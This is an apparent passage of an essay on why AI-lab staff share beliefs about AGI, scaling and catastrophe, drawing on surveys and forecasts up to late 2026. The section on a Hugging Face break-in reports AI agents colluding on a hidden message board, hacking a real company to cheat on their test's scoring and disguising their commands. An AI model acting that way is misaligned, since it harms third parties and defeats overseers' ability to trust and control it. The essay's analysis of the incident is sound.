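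The beliefs about AGI and scaling probably remained more common among staff than the fear of catastrophe as the workforce grew. A programmer who applied in 2026 had seen years of rapid progress and very likely used Claude at work, and could therefore expect further progress without having read Kurzweil or LessWrong. Many applicants had formed this belief on their own, so Anthropic did not need to screen for it.

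Amodei's public writing may help to preserve the belief that careful people should build AGI. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, which Fore quotes, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought it possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. People considering a job there can read the essay first, and those who favour a pause will know that the chief executive disagrees with them. Such an essay can attract people who agree and persuade some who are unsure. It also gives employees an argument to use when they have to defend their work to friends.

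Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such recruits accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, hoping those companies will adopt the practice too. He did not say how many recruits had joined for this reason, and new employees have an obvious reason to emphasise safety over equity when talking to the chief executive. If the tactic succeeds, it should also weaken self-selection, because a practice that every lab has adopted is no longer a reason to choose Anthropic.

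Growth creates a similar problem for the culture interview. Schneider's model predicts that interviewers will favour people like themselves, which preserves a culture as long as the interviewers come from it. More than four-fifths of the staff have joined since the end of 2024, so many of the interviewers whom colleagues nominate may be recent arrivals who choose people more like the workforce of 2025 than that of 2022.

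Anthropic may hold the best evidence on how far its staff have changed. If interviewers kept notes, the company could compare the answers successful candidates gave in 2022 and 2026. It would have to account for the later candidates having heard more about the questions and having much more money at stake when they answered.

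## Testing whether the beliefs came before the experience

Nobody outside Anthropic can read its interview notes, so researchers who want to know why experts agree about AI have had to compare groups of experts. AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, made an early attempt in 2015. It assumed that a person's timeline depends partly on their knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and how they read the history of technology. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to specialise in AGI. AGI researchers should therefore give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people chosen at random would.

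AI Impacts checked this against the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute). It took each prediction to mean the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000:

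| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades before other AI researchers did. The most optimistic people in the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty. This fits the selection argument well, since someone who doesn't expect AGI until the next century has little reason to make a career of it now. But 13 predictions, spread over at least 12 years, are a very small sample. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute suggested that computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views.

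AI Impacts conceded that expertise could explain the gap, because AGI researchers may have known something the others did not. Wishful thinking could also explain it, as could the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. AI Impacts therefore treated two decades as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. Selection would not make the forecasts wrong either, since the optimists drawn to the field could be right about AI.

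### Two labs with the same survey result

A lab can sort people more sharply than career choice does, because its recruiters add their own preferences to the applicants'. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 10,000 engineers could apply to a lab, and 1,000 of them believe that AGI is near. Half of the believers apply, but only a tenth of the others, so the lab receives 500 applications from believers and 900 from everyone else. It hires 20% of the believers who apply and 10% of the others, so 100 of its 190 recruits (53%) are believers. Each year after that, 90% of the believers stay, but only 80% of the others. After three years, 73 believers and 46 others remain, and the believers' share has risen to 61% without anyone changing their mind.

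A second lab also hires 190 engineers, but believers are no more likely than others to apply or to get an offer. It starts with 19 believers and 171 doubters. Nobody leaves, and over three years the work converts 97 of the doubters (57%). The lab now has 116 believers, which is again 61% of its engineers.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Believers on the first day | 53% | 10% |
| Believers after three years | 61% | 61% |
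| Staff who changed their minds | none | about half |

An outsider who surveyed both labs in the third year would get the same result from each. But the agreement is much stronger evidence for the beliefs at the second lab, because 97 people there saw evidence or heard an argument that changed their minds.

Odds make it easier to see how much each step contributes. In the first lab's pool there is one believer for every nine doubters. Applications multiply those odds by 5 and hiring multiplies them by 2. Departures multiply them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each year, which comes to 1.42 over three years:

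1/9 × 5 × 2 × 1.42 = 1.58 believers per doubter, or 61%

Departures contribute least here, and at this rate they would take about six years to match the effect of hiring. Resignations may not be the most important part of selection at the labs, even though they are the most visible.

Real labs probably combine the two processes. If believers were five times as likely to apply but had no advantage afterwards, they would make up 36% of recruits, and 40% of the doubters would have to come to believe on the job to bring the share of believers to 61%. Many other combinations would also produce 61%. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know how many people believed on their first day. Asking them three years later is less reliable, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

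### Opinion among other AI researchers

How strongly a lab selects for a belief also depends on how common that belief is among the people it could have hired. Surveys of AI researchers give a rough idea of this.

Belief in scaling seems to have been a minority view. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, of whom 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, of whom only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. If a quarter of the engineers in the invented example had started as believers instead of a tenth, the first lab would have ended up with 83% believers. A lab could therefore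 be nearly unanimous on scaling without hiring only believers.

Field also compared people in different jobs, who rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

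Industry engineers and researchers were the least convinced that current methods lead to AGI and the most likely to think people exaggerate the risks. That counts against a simple version of the exposure explanation, in which building AI systems is enough to persuade anyone. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and Field did not report how many of them worked at a frontier lab. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

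The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Legg's worry about machines that resist being switched off. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Reading about them may well make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

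Estimates of how many researchers fear a catastrophe vary widely with the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of forecasts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2023. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that very advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often.

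O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for a probability of extinction at all, because doing so treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. But the two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about faked videos in the next election.

Measuring selection depends on knowing how common a belief is among the people a lab could have hired. Suppose 60% of a lab's staff feared a catastrophe and none had changed their minds since they applied. If 38% of the researchers it could have hired shared that fear, selection would have multiplied the odds of holding it by about 2.4. If only 3% did, selection would have multiplied those odds by nearly 50. A researcher would have to ask staff and outsiders exactly the same question before calling the selection mild or extreme.

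The choice of outsiders for comparison also matters. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in an earlier Pew Research Center survey, though neither figure is for lab staff.

### The field's forecasts after ChatGPT

Grace and colleagues had run almost the same survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 fourteen months later. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by one year.

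No one selected these researchers for their beliefs between the two surveys, and most did not work at a frontier lab, so the change in their forecasts is probably the best evidence that seeing AI improve shortens people's timelines. The evidence is imperfect because different people answered each survey and only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years. But both surveys used both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

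The same year of progress did not make researchers more afraid. Their median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Experience therefore seems to affect belief in early AGI and belief in catastrophe differently. If a lab's staff fear AGI more than the rest of the field does, selection and the influence of frightened colleagues are better explanations than watching models improve.

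A few smaller findings also suggest that experience in general has little effect on timelines. Years of work in AI made no significant difference, though each group in that comparison had only 36 to 65 people. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected the milestone about 11 years sooner than everyone else, a difference that may predate their careers.

The shift after ChatGPT also makes trends inside a lab harder to interpret. A company that hired the same way in 2022 and 2024 would have hired more people with short timelines in 2024, because timelines had shortened across the field. Its staff might notice the increase and mistakenly attribute it to the company's interviews.

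The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has the advantage of following the same people over time. They belong to the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of the 264 changed their estimates by one level or less, while 15% raised them by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one level.

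AI improved a lot in those nine months, yet most of the panel hardly changed their minds. This makes selection at the labs more plausible, since hiring for a belief has a lasting effect only if recruits keep it. But the scale is coarse, and economists who read about AI in the news may react more slowly than researchers who see each new model before its release.

### Surveys that include company staff

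Conjecture, a small company founded to work on AI alignment, published a survey of its own staff, which the frontier labs apparently have not done. Twenty-three employees responded in April 2023 (Conjecture, 2023). Their median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction was 70%, rising to 80% when they included people misusing AI. Most of those who gave a date for AGI chose 2030 or 2035.

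A reader on LessWrong advised others not to change their views on the basis of Conjecture's staff survey. The company's founder, Connor Leahy, put the chance of doom at about 90% and had started Conjecture specifically for a world in which AGI would arrive very soon. Organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders, so the survey results would probably have been much the same whether or not the danger was real. The reader added that similar results from Facebook's AI staff would be far stronger evidence. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, and somewhat less to Google DeepMind since its merger with Google Brain.

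The closest thing to a random sample of AI company staff is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 27 researchers and engineers from companies that develop or apply the most advanced models, along with 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. For most of the analysis they combined the first two groups as "AI experts".

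Opinions varied more within each group than between groups. On average, economists gave a 39% chance that AI progress to 2030 would be slow, and superforecasters gave 45%. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers ran from 16.5% to 60%. The AI experts did expect faster economic growth than the economists if very capable AI arrived, forecasting 5.3% a year around 2050 against the economists' 3.5%. But they did not look like a group that recruiters had picked for one opinion about the pace of progress.

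That is some evidence against strong selection for short timelines, though less than it seems. The policy specialists' answers may have masked a distinctive view among the 27 company staff, not all of whom worked at frontier labs. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which would not attract many people with millions of dollars in shares. The questions may also have blurred real differences. Respondents divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and even the slow scenario had AI handling half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. A sceptic who expected less than that had no slower scenario to choose. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises a similar question in LEAP for offering only three scenarios.

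LEAP's first results support the same conclusion as those of Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier labs did. If the labs' ordinary staff resemble other industry professionals, the leaders' public statements are a poor guide to what their employees think, but the institute did not report lab staff's forecasts separately.

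### Lab researchers in their own words

One very small study does separate them. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier labs (which they took to include Meta and xAI), four who had left such labs and nine academics. They asked whether AI systems would come to do AI research themselves, and whether this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each system designs a better successor faster than the last.

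Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. The academics were divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. The four former lab researchers were also divided. Their mixed views fit both the selection explanation, since doubters are more likely to leave, and the incentive explanation, since people who have left have less incentive to believe. In a group this small, the split could easily be chance.

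The interviewees offered all three explanations for the gap. Lab researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. One former lab researcher thought the main cause was "having first-person experience of how fast things have gone", and recalled that people inside the labs had heard many arguments that progress would stop and had seen them turn out false. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

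Colleagues also seem to influence what staff believe. All the lab researchers said that people at work regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that this was encouraged. One added that even staff who are "not believers in AGI or something" join in, which shows that doubters work at the labs and keep hearing about the idea from colleagues.

Universities are not a neutral comparison, because selection and incentives affect the views expressed there as well as in the labs. One academic said that scepticism is part of the culture, and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If believers leave universities for the labs and those who remain keep quiet, comparing the two groups will overstate how unusual lab staff are.

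The sample is also skewed. The team invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts from MATS, the AI safety fellowship. People who agree to spend an hour discussing an intelligence explosion have probably thought about it more than most. The team also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the participants' positions into categories.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed lab researchers more informally. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she talks to researchers, some of them friends and others strangers, for an hour each, off the record, about AI in general. She asks each of them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all said they had no idea, and that they did not think many jobs would be left.

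Sun heard this from libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics. The view does not help their employers, and they shared it in private, so they were probably not repeating a company line. This is evidence against the idea that incentives lead staff to profess a belief in powerful AI that they don't hold, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that a stake in the company changes what they privately think.

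The researchers agreed much less about why they were building AI. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, and some thought it would happen whatever they did. Others wanted to make themselves secure before automation created a "permanent underclass". A few prominent people in the wider AI community told Sun that they did not mind, or would even prefer, AI systems running the world instead of humans. She does not think this view is common at the labs. But if motives vary as much as she reports, the labs have not recruited staff who share the belief that careful people should build AGI first, since several of these motives have nothing to do with care.

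Sun also thinks that the insult "doomer", which in Silicon Valley suggests someone timid who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution, steers impressionable young people away from safety work. If so, status can draw people towards a lab's product teams and away from its safety team before anyone interviews them. Sun did not say how many researchers she spoke to, and people willing to confide in a journalist may be unusual.

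Because there are so few surveys, people can take one employee's views as those of the whole company. In September 2026 Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had publicly agreed with Coxon, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He leads a team that works on preventing this, so his "we" may be more accurate for the people around him than for the engineers and salespeople elsewhere in the company.

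### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

A few people are on record both before and after they changed their minds. Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. By the spring of 2023 he no longer thought so, and that May he resigned from Google to speak freely about the danger. He had been struck by an advantage digital systems have over brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it all, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. He later put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% to 20%.

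Bengio revised his forecast around the same time, while running a university laboratory in Montreal. That supports the exposure explanation, but it also shows that anyone who could use a chatbot might have had much of the same exposure.

Both men had spent decades defending neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and Sutskever was one of Hinton's students. In 2023 they changed their minds about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it was, but they still believed neural networks were the right approach. That belief was partly why they had been doing this work long before 2023.

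Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, but he did not become alarmed about AI as they did. Field cites him as someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. He led AI research at Meta, knew the technology as well as they did and had seen the same public systems, so the evidence alone was not enough to persuade everyone who understood it. Hinton and Bengio also may not have changed their minds independently, since they knew each other well.

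Individual histories are just as mixed. Legg had his AGI timeline years before DeepMind existed, Amodei came to believe in scaling through his experiments at Baidu, and Vendrov lost confidence in Anthropic's strategy after he joined.

None of these people is typical. Reporters covered Hinton because he was famous and had changed his mind. A researcher who tried the same models in 2023, found them impressive and kept their existing beliefs gave no interviews about it. Legg's 2001 forecast is well known because his company succeeded. Other software engineers may have read Kurzweil that year and expected AGI by 2028, but made their careers outside AI. These stories show that both kinds of history happen, but collecting more of them would not show how common each is.

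Hinton's and Bengio's timelines moved in the same direction as those of the thousands of less famous researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. Their growing fear was unusual, since the field's median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change.

### Records that would separate the explanations

A lab could answer most of these questions by recording what people believe when they apply, after a year and when they leave, and by following rejected candidates over the same period. It would need to ask about each of the four founding beliefs separately, in the same words every time. Applicants would have to trust that recruiters could not see their answers, or they would give the ones they thought the company wanted. To earn that trust, the lab could have an outside organisation hold the data.

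Each comparison would isolate one step in the selection of staff. Comparing applicants with similar engineers who did not apply would show how far belief draws people to the company. Comparing recruits with rejected candidates would show how far the company screens for belief, and comparing leavers with stayers would show the effect of attrition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise, and LEAP has shown that such repeated questioning is practical.

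The rejected candidates are essential for measuring the effect of exposure. Those who just missed an offer make the best comparison, because they resemble those who just got one. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 60% of the doubters a lab hires become believers within a year, and that 45% of the doubters it narrowly rejected also do, while working at banks and universities. Then most of the change came from news and public products, and working at the lab added only 15 percentage points.

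Some further comparisons would help to separate the influence of the AI systems from that of colleagues. Labs usually give a new model to some teams before others. If those teams shorten their timelines before the rest, using the model probably changed their minds. If people's answers instead drift towards their own manager's, the influence probably came from colleagues.

Testing the incentive explanation requires comparing people with different amounts of money at stake. Anthropic's stock market listing created an unusual opportunity to do this, because two engineers doing the same job may hold very different amounts of stock depending on when they joined. A company could compare how their answers change after they are free to sell. It would have to allow for the earlier recruit having come from a smaller and more carefully chosen workforce, which makes the answers from before they joined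 especially important.

Rejected candidates have little reason to keep filling in a company's questionnaires, but paying them would help. Grace and colleagues found in a pilot that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially. Persuading the labs to take part may be harder. Hubinger's remark was one employee's opinion, yet it caused an uproar weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. A company that measured its staff's beliefs properly might have to disclose that several hundred of them thought its product could kill everyone, or that most of them had never thought much about the risk.

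## How the founding beliefs have fared by the end of 2026

A lab that hired people for believing in AGI may have hired people who were right. How staff came to hold a belief affects how strongly their agreement supports it, but events can also test the belief. By December 2026, events had tested some of the founding beliefs much more severely than others.

### AGI within decades

Legg's forecast is not yet due. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and the curve he published on his blog that year implies a chance of slightly over 40% that it would arrive by the end of 2026. No AI system yet matches people on practically all cognitive tasks, but this is consistent with his forecast, which made a later arrival more likely. The forecast is hard to refute, since AGI in 2035 would still fall within the range he thought likely.

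Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

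| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

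Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters. Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

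Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result supports a view he already held. But he published his forecasts beforehand and counted his own misses as well as other people's. He also points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The optimists have been right mainly about mathematics, programming and revenue, which is well short of AI being able to do practically any cognitive task.

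AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less favorable to the company leaders. By August it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Its results differ from Todd's partly because it gives no credit for a prediction that comes true a year late, while Todd treats a year's delay as a small error. It also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

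The most dramatic recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

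They changed their minds mainly because of one estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

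Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' dates have also moved a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

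The 2027 prediction could therefore easily be wrong by some years. But the founding belief was only that AGI is achievable within decades, and the evidence for that looks much stronger now than when Legg was testing whether job applicants would laugh at the idea.

### The surviving version of the scaling belief

Kaplan was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. In December 2026, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

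Most of the 2026 Claude models used surprisingly little training compute, less than seven times as much as the best models of 2023. Anthropic estimated that those earlier models took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. At the pace the company expected in 2023, training compute would have grown about 180-fold by now.

The figure apparently includes all stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But the wording was "most", not "all", and a commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Other companies' models may have too.

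OpenAI's data suggest something similar. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any further training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was much more capable. Mowshowitz concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models had come from training after pretraining, when reinforcement learning taught models to reason through problems.

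Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

None of this refutes the scaling laws, which concern loss, not capability. A company that has found a cheaper way to improve its models doesn't have to keep lowering the loss. Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The data come from only 13 models, tested on a small sample of OpenAI's own code,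 so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from algorithms and how much from computation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved performance as much as using 12 times more computation, and better model designs improved it as much as using 3.7 times more. But Patel and Han think the designs mattered mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down. Such an improvement may be indispensable in a large run even if it looks minor in a small experiment.

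*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of the same problem. A new design might save about a tenth of the computation in a small run but three-quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. The larger saving depends on both the design and the computers used for the bigger run, so it is a mistake to credit either one with all of it.

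Labs also need computers to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This fits Sutskever's 2017 claim that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, but fits less well with Karpathy's suggestion a few months later that computing power might be enough for AGI because the core algorithms had hardly changed.

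So the belief has survived in a modified form. Neural networks trained first to predict enormous amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning have kept getting more capable as labs added computation, better data and many improvements in method. No lab has had to abandon neural networks or prediction for something wholly new. A stronger belief, that enlarging the models of 2020 would account for most later progress, has held up poorly. The modified version also owes much to DeepMind, whose early researchers bet on reinforcement learning before OpenAI's language models existed.

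No one yet knows whether this combination will reach AGI without another large idea. In a survey of AI researchers, 76% doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Scaling has produced more than most people expected, but those researchers have not yet been proved wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a very difficult cybersecurity test that each was supposed to work on alone. According to METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work among themselves. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Most of those were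 apparently trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected.

OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders also cannot be sure how much happened altogether, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

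The incident is good evidence for part of Legg's old argument, that a capable machine could deceive people and gather resources without malice. While trying to score well on a test, the agents broke into another company's computers, and some disguised the commands they were running, though nobody had asked them to do either. This is a real case of behaviour that some people thought belonged only in philosophical arguments.

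A catastrophe, though, would require much more to go wrong. AI systems would have to keep a long-term goal that conflicts with human survival, remain hidden or resist removal once people were looking for them, and gain enough control over weapons, infrastructure or institutions to win. The agents in July were trying to beat a scoring program. They had no known plan to survive the test, and investigators could reconstruct much of what they did from the agents' own messages. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, so it was partly an ordinary security failure by OpenAI.

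How far the incident should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening by now if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Someone who accepts those numbers should double their odds of catastrophe, which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 18% and an estimate of 1% to about 2%. The higher estimate would still be about nine times the lower one, compared with ten times before.

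The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the question either. People worried about AI mostly expected the worst danger to come from systems at or above human level, so they would have predicted no catastrophe by 2026 almost as confidently as everyone else. Its absence therefore doesn't disprove their warnings. Some of the steps they thought would lead to catastrophe have become more plausible, and the final ones remain untested.

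### Did it help for careful people to build?

The belief that careful people should build AGI, or be among the first to, is partly moral, so events alone cannot settle it. But its supporters also predicted that a careful lab could influence the others, and there is some evidence that this happened. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 policy with prompting similar policies at OpenAI and DeepMind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed frontier safety commitments, according to Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, says some developers now specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to make biological weapons.

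An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how this influence can work. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, accepting that competitors would learn from them, and proposed that labs use such measurements to agree on limits. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and said he was responding in kind. In this case Anthropic followed the example of OpenAI, which its founders had left because they thought it careless.

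Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have. If Anthropic does this and its rivals copy it, that would be stronger evidence than signed voluntary commitments, because outsiders could see whether a company was keeping its word.

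Critics begin with the labs' own histories. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, and each group thought it was adding a more careful competitor, though companies already in the race could see only another competitor. If people keep founding labs because they think nobody else is careful enough, no lab will have the lead that was supposed to give a careful developer time to take precautions.

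Anthropic's position has moved in the direction the critics feared. The essay *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Amodei had given Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment. By December 2026, Kaplan was counting Claude models among those that had advanced the frontier.

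*The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, helps explain how a safety-minded company can end up there. It argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so a shortage of computing power or a failed training run would endanger that work too. This reasoning is reasonable for any one company, but it gives every lab with a safety team a safety reason to keep up with the others, even at a pace that none of them thinks wise.

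Both effects are probably real, but nobody can tell which was larger without knowing how the last decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic. The available evidence counts against the more ambitious version of the belief, in which a careful group reaches AGI first and decides how to use it. At least three groups are close together, and none trusts the others to make that decision. The modest version, in which a careful lab improves what the others do, has more support. How much this helps depends on whether the improved practices would work on systems more capable than any so far, and Lifland and colleagues think the companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

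An agreement on limits would strengthen the modest version considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing one, but they disagree about what to measure. Limiting pretraining loss alone might not slow progress by much. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among publicly downloadable models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones were still better, and this improvement was about half as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall. It is unclear whether this holds for the labs' private models.

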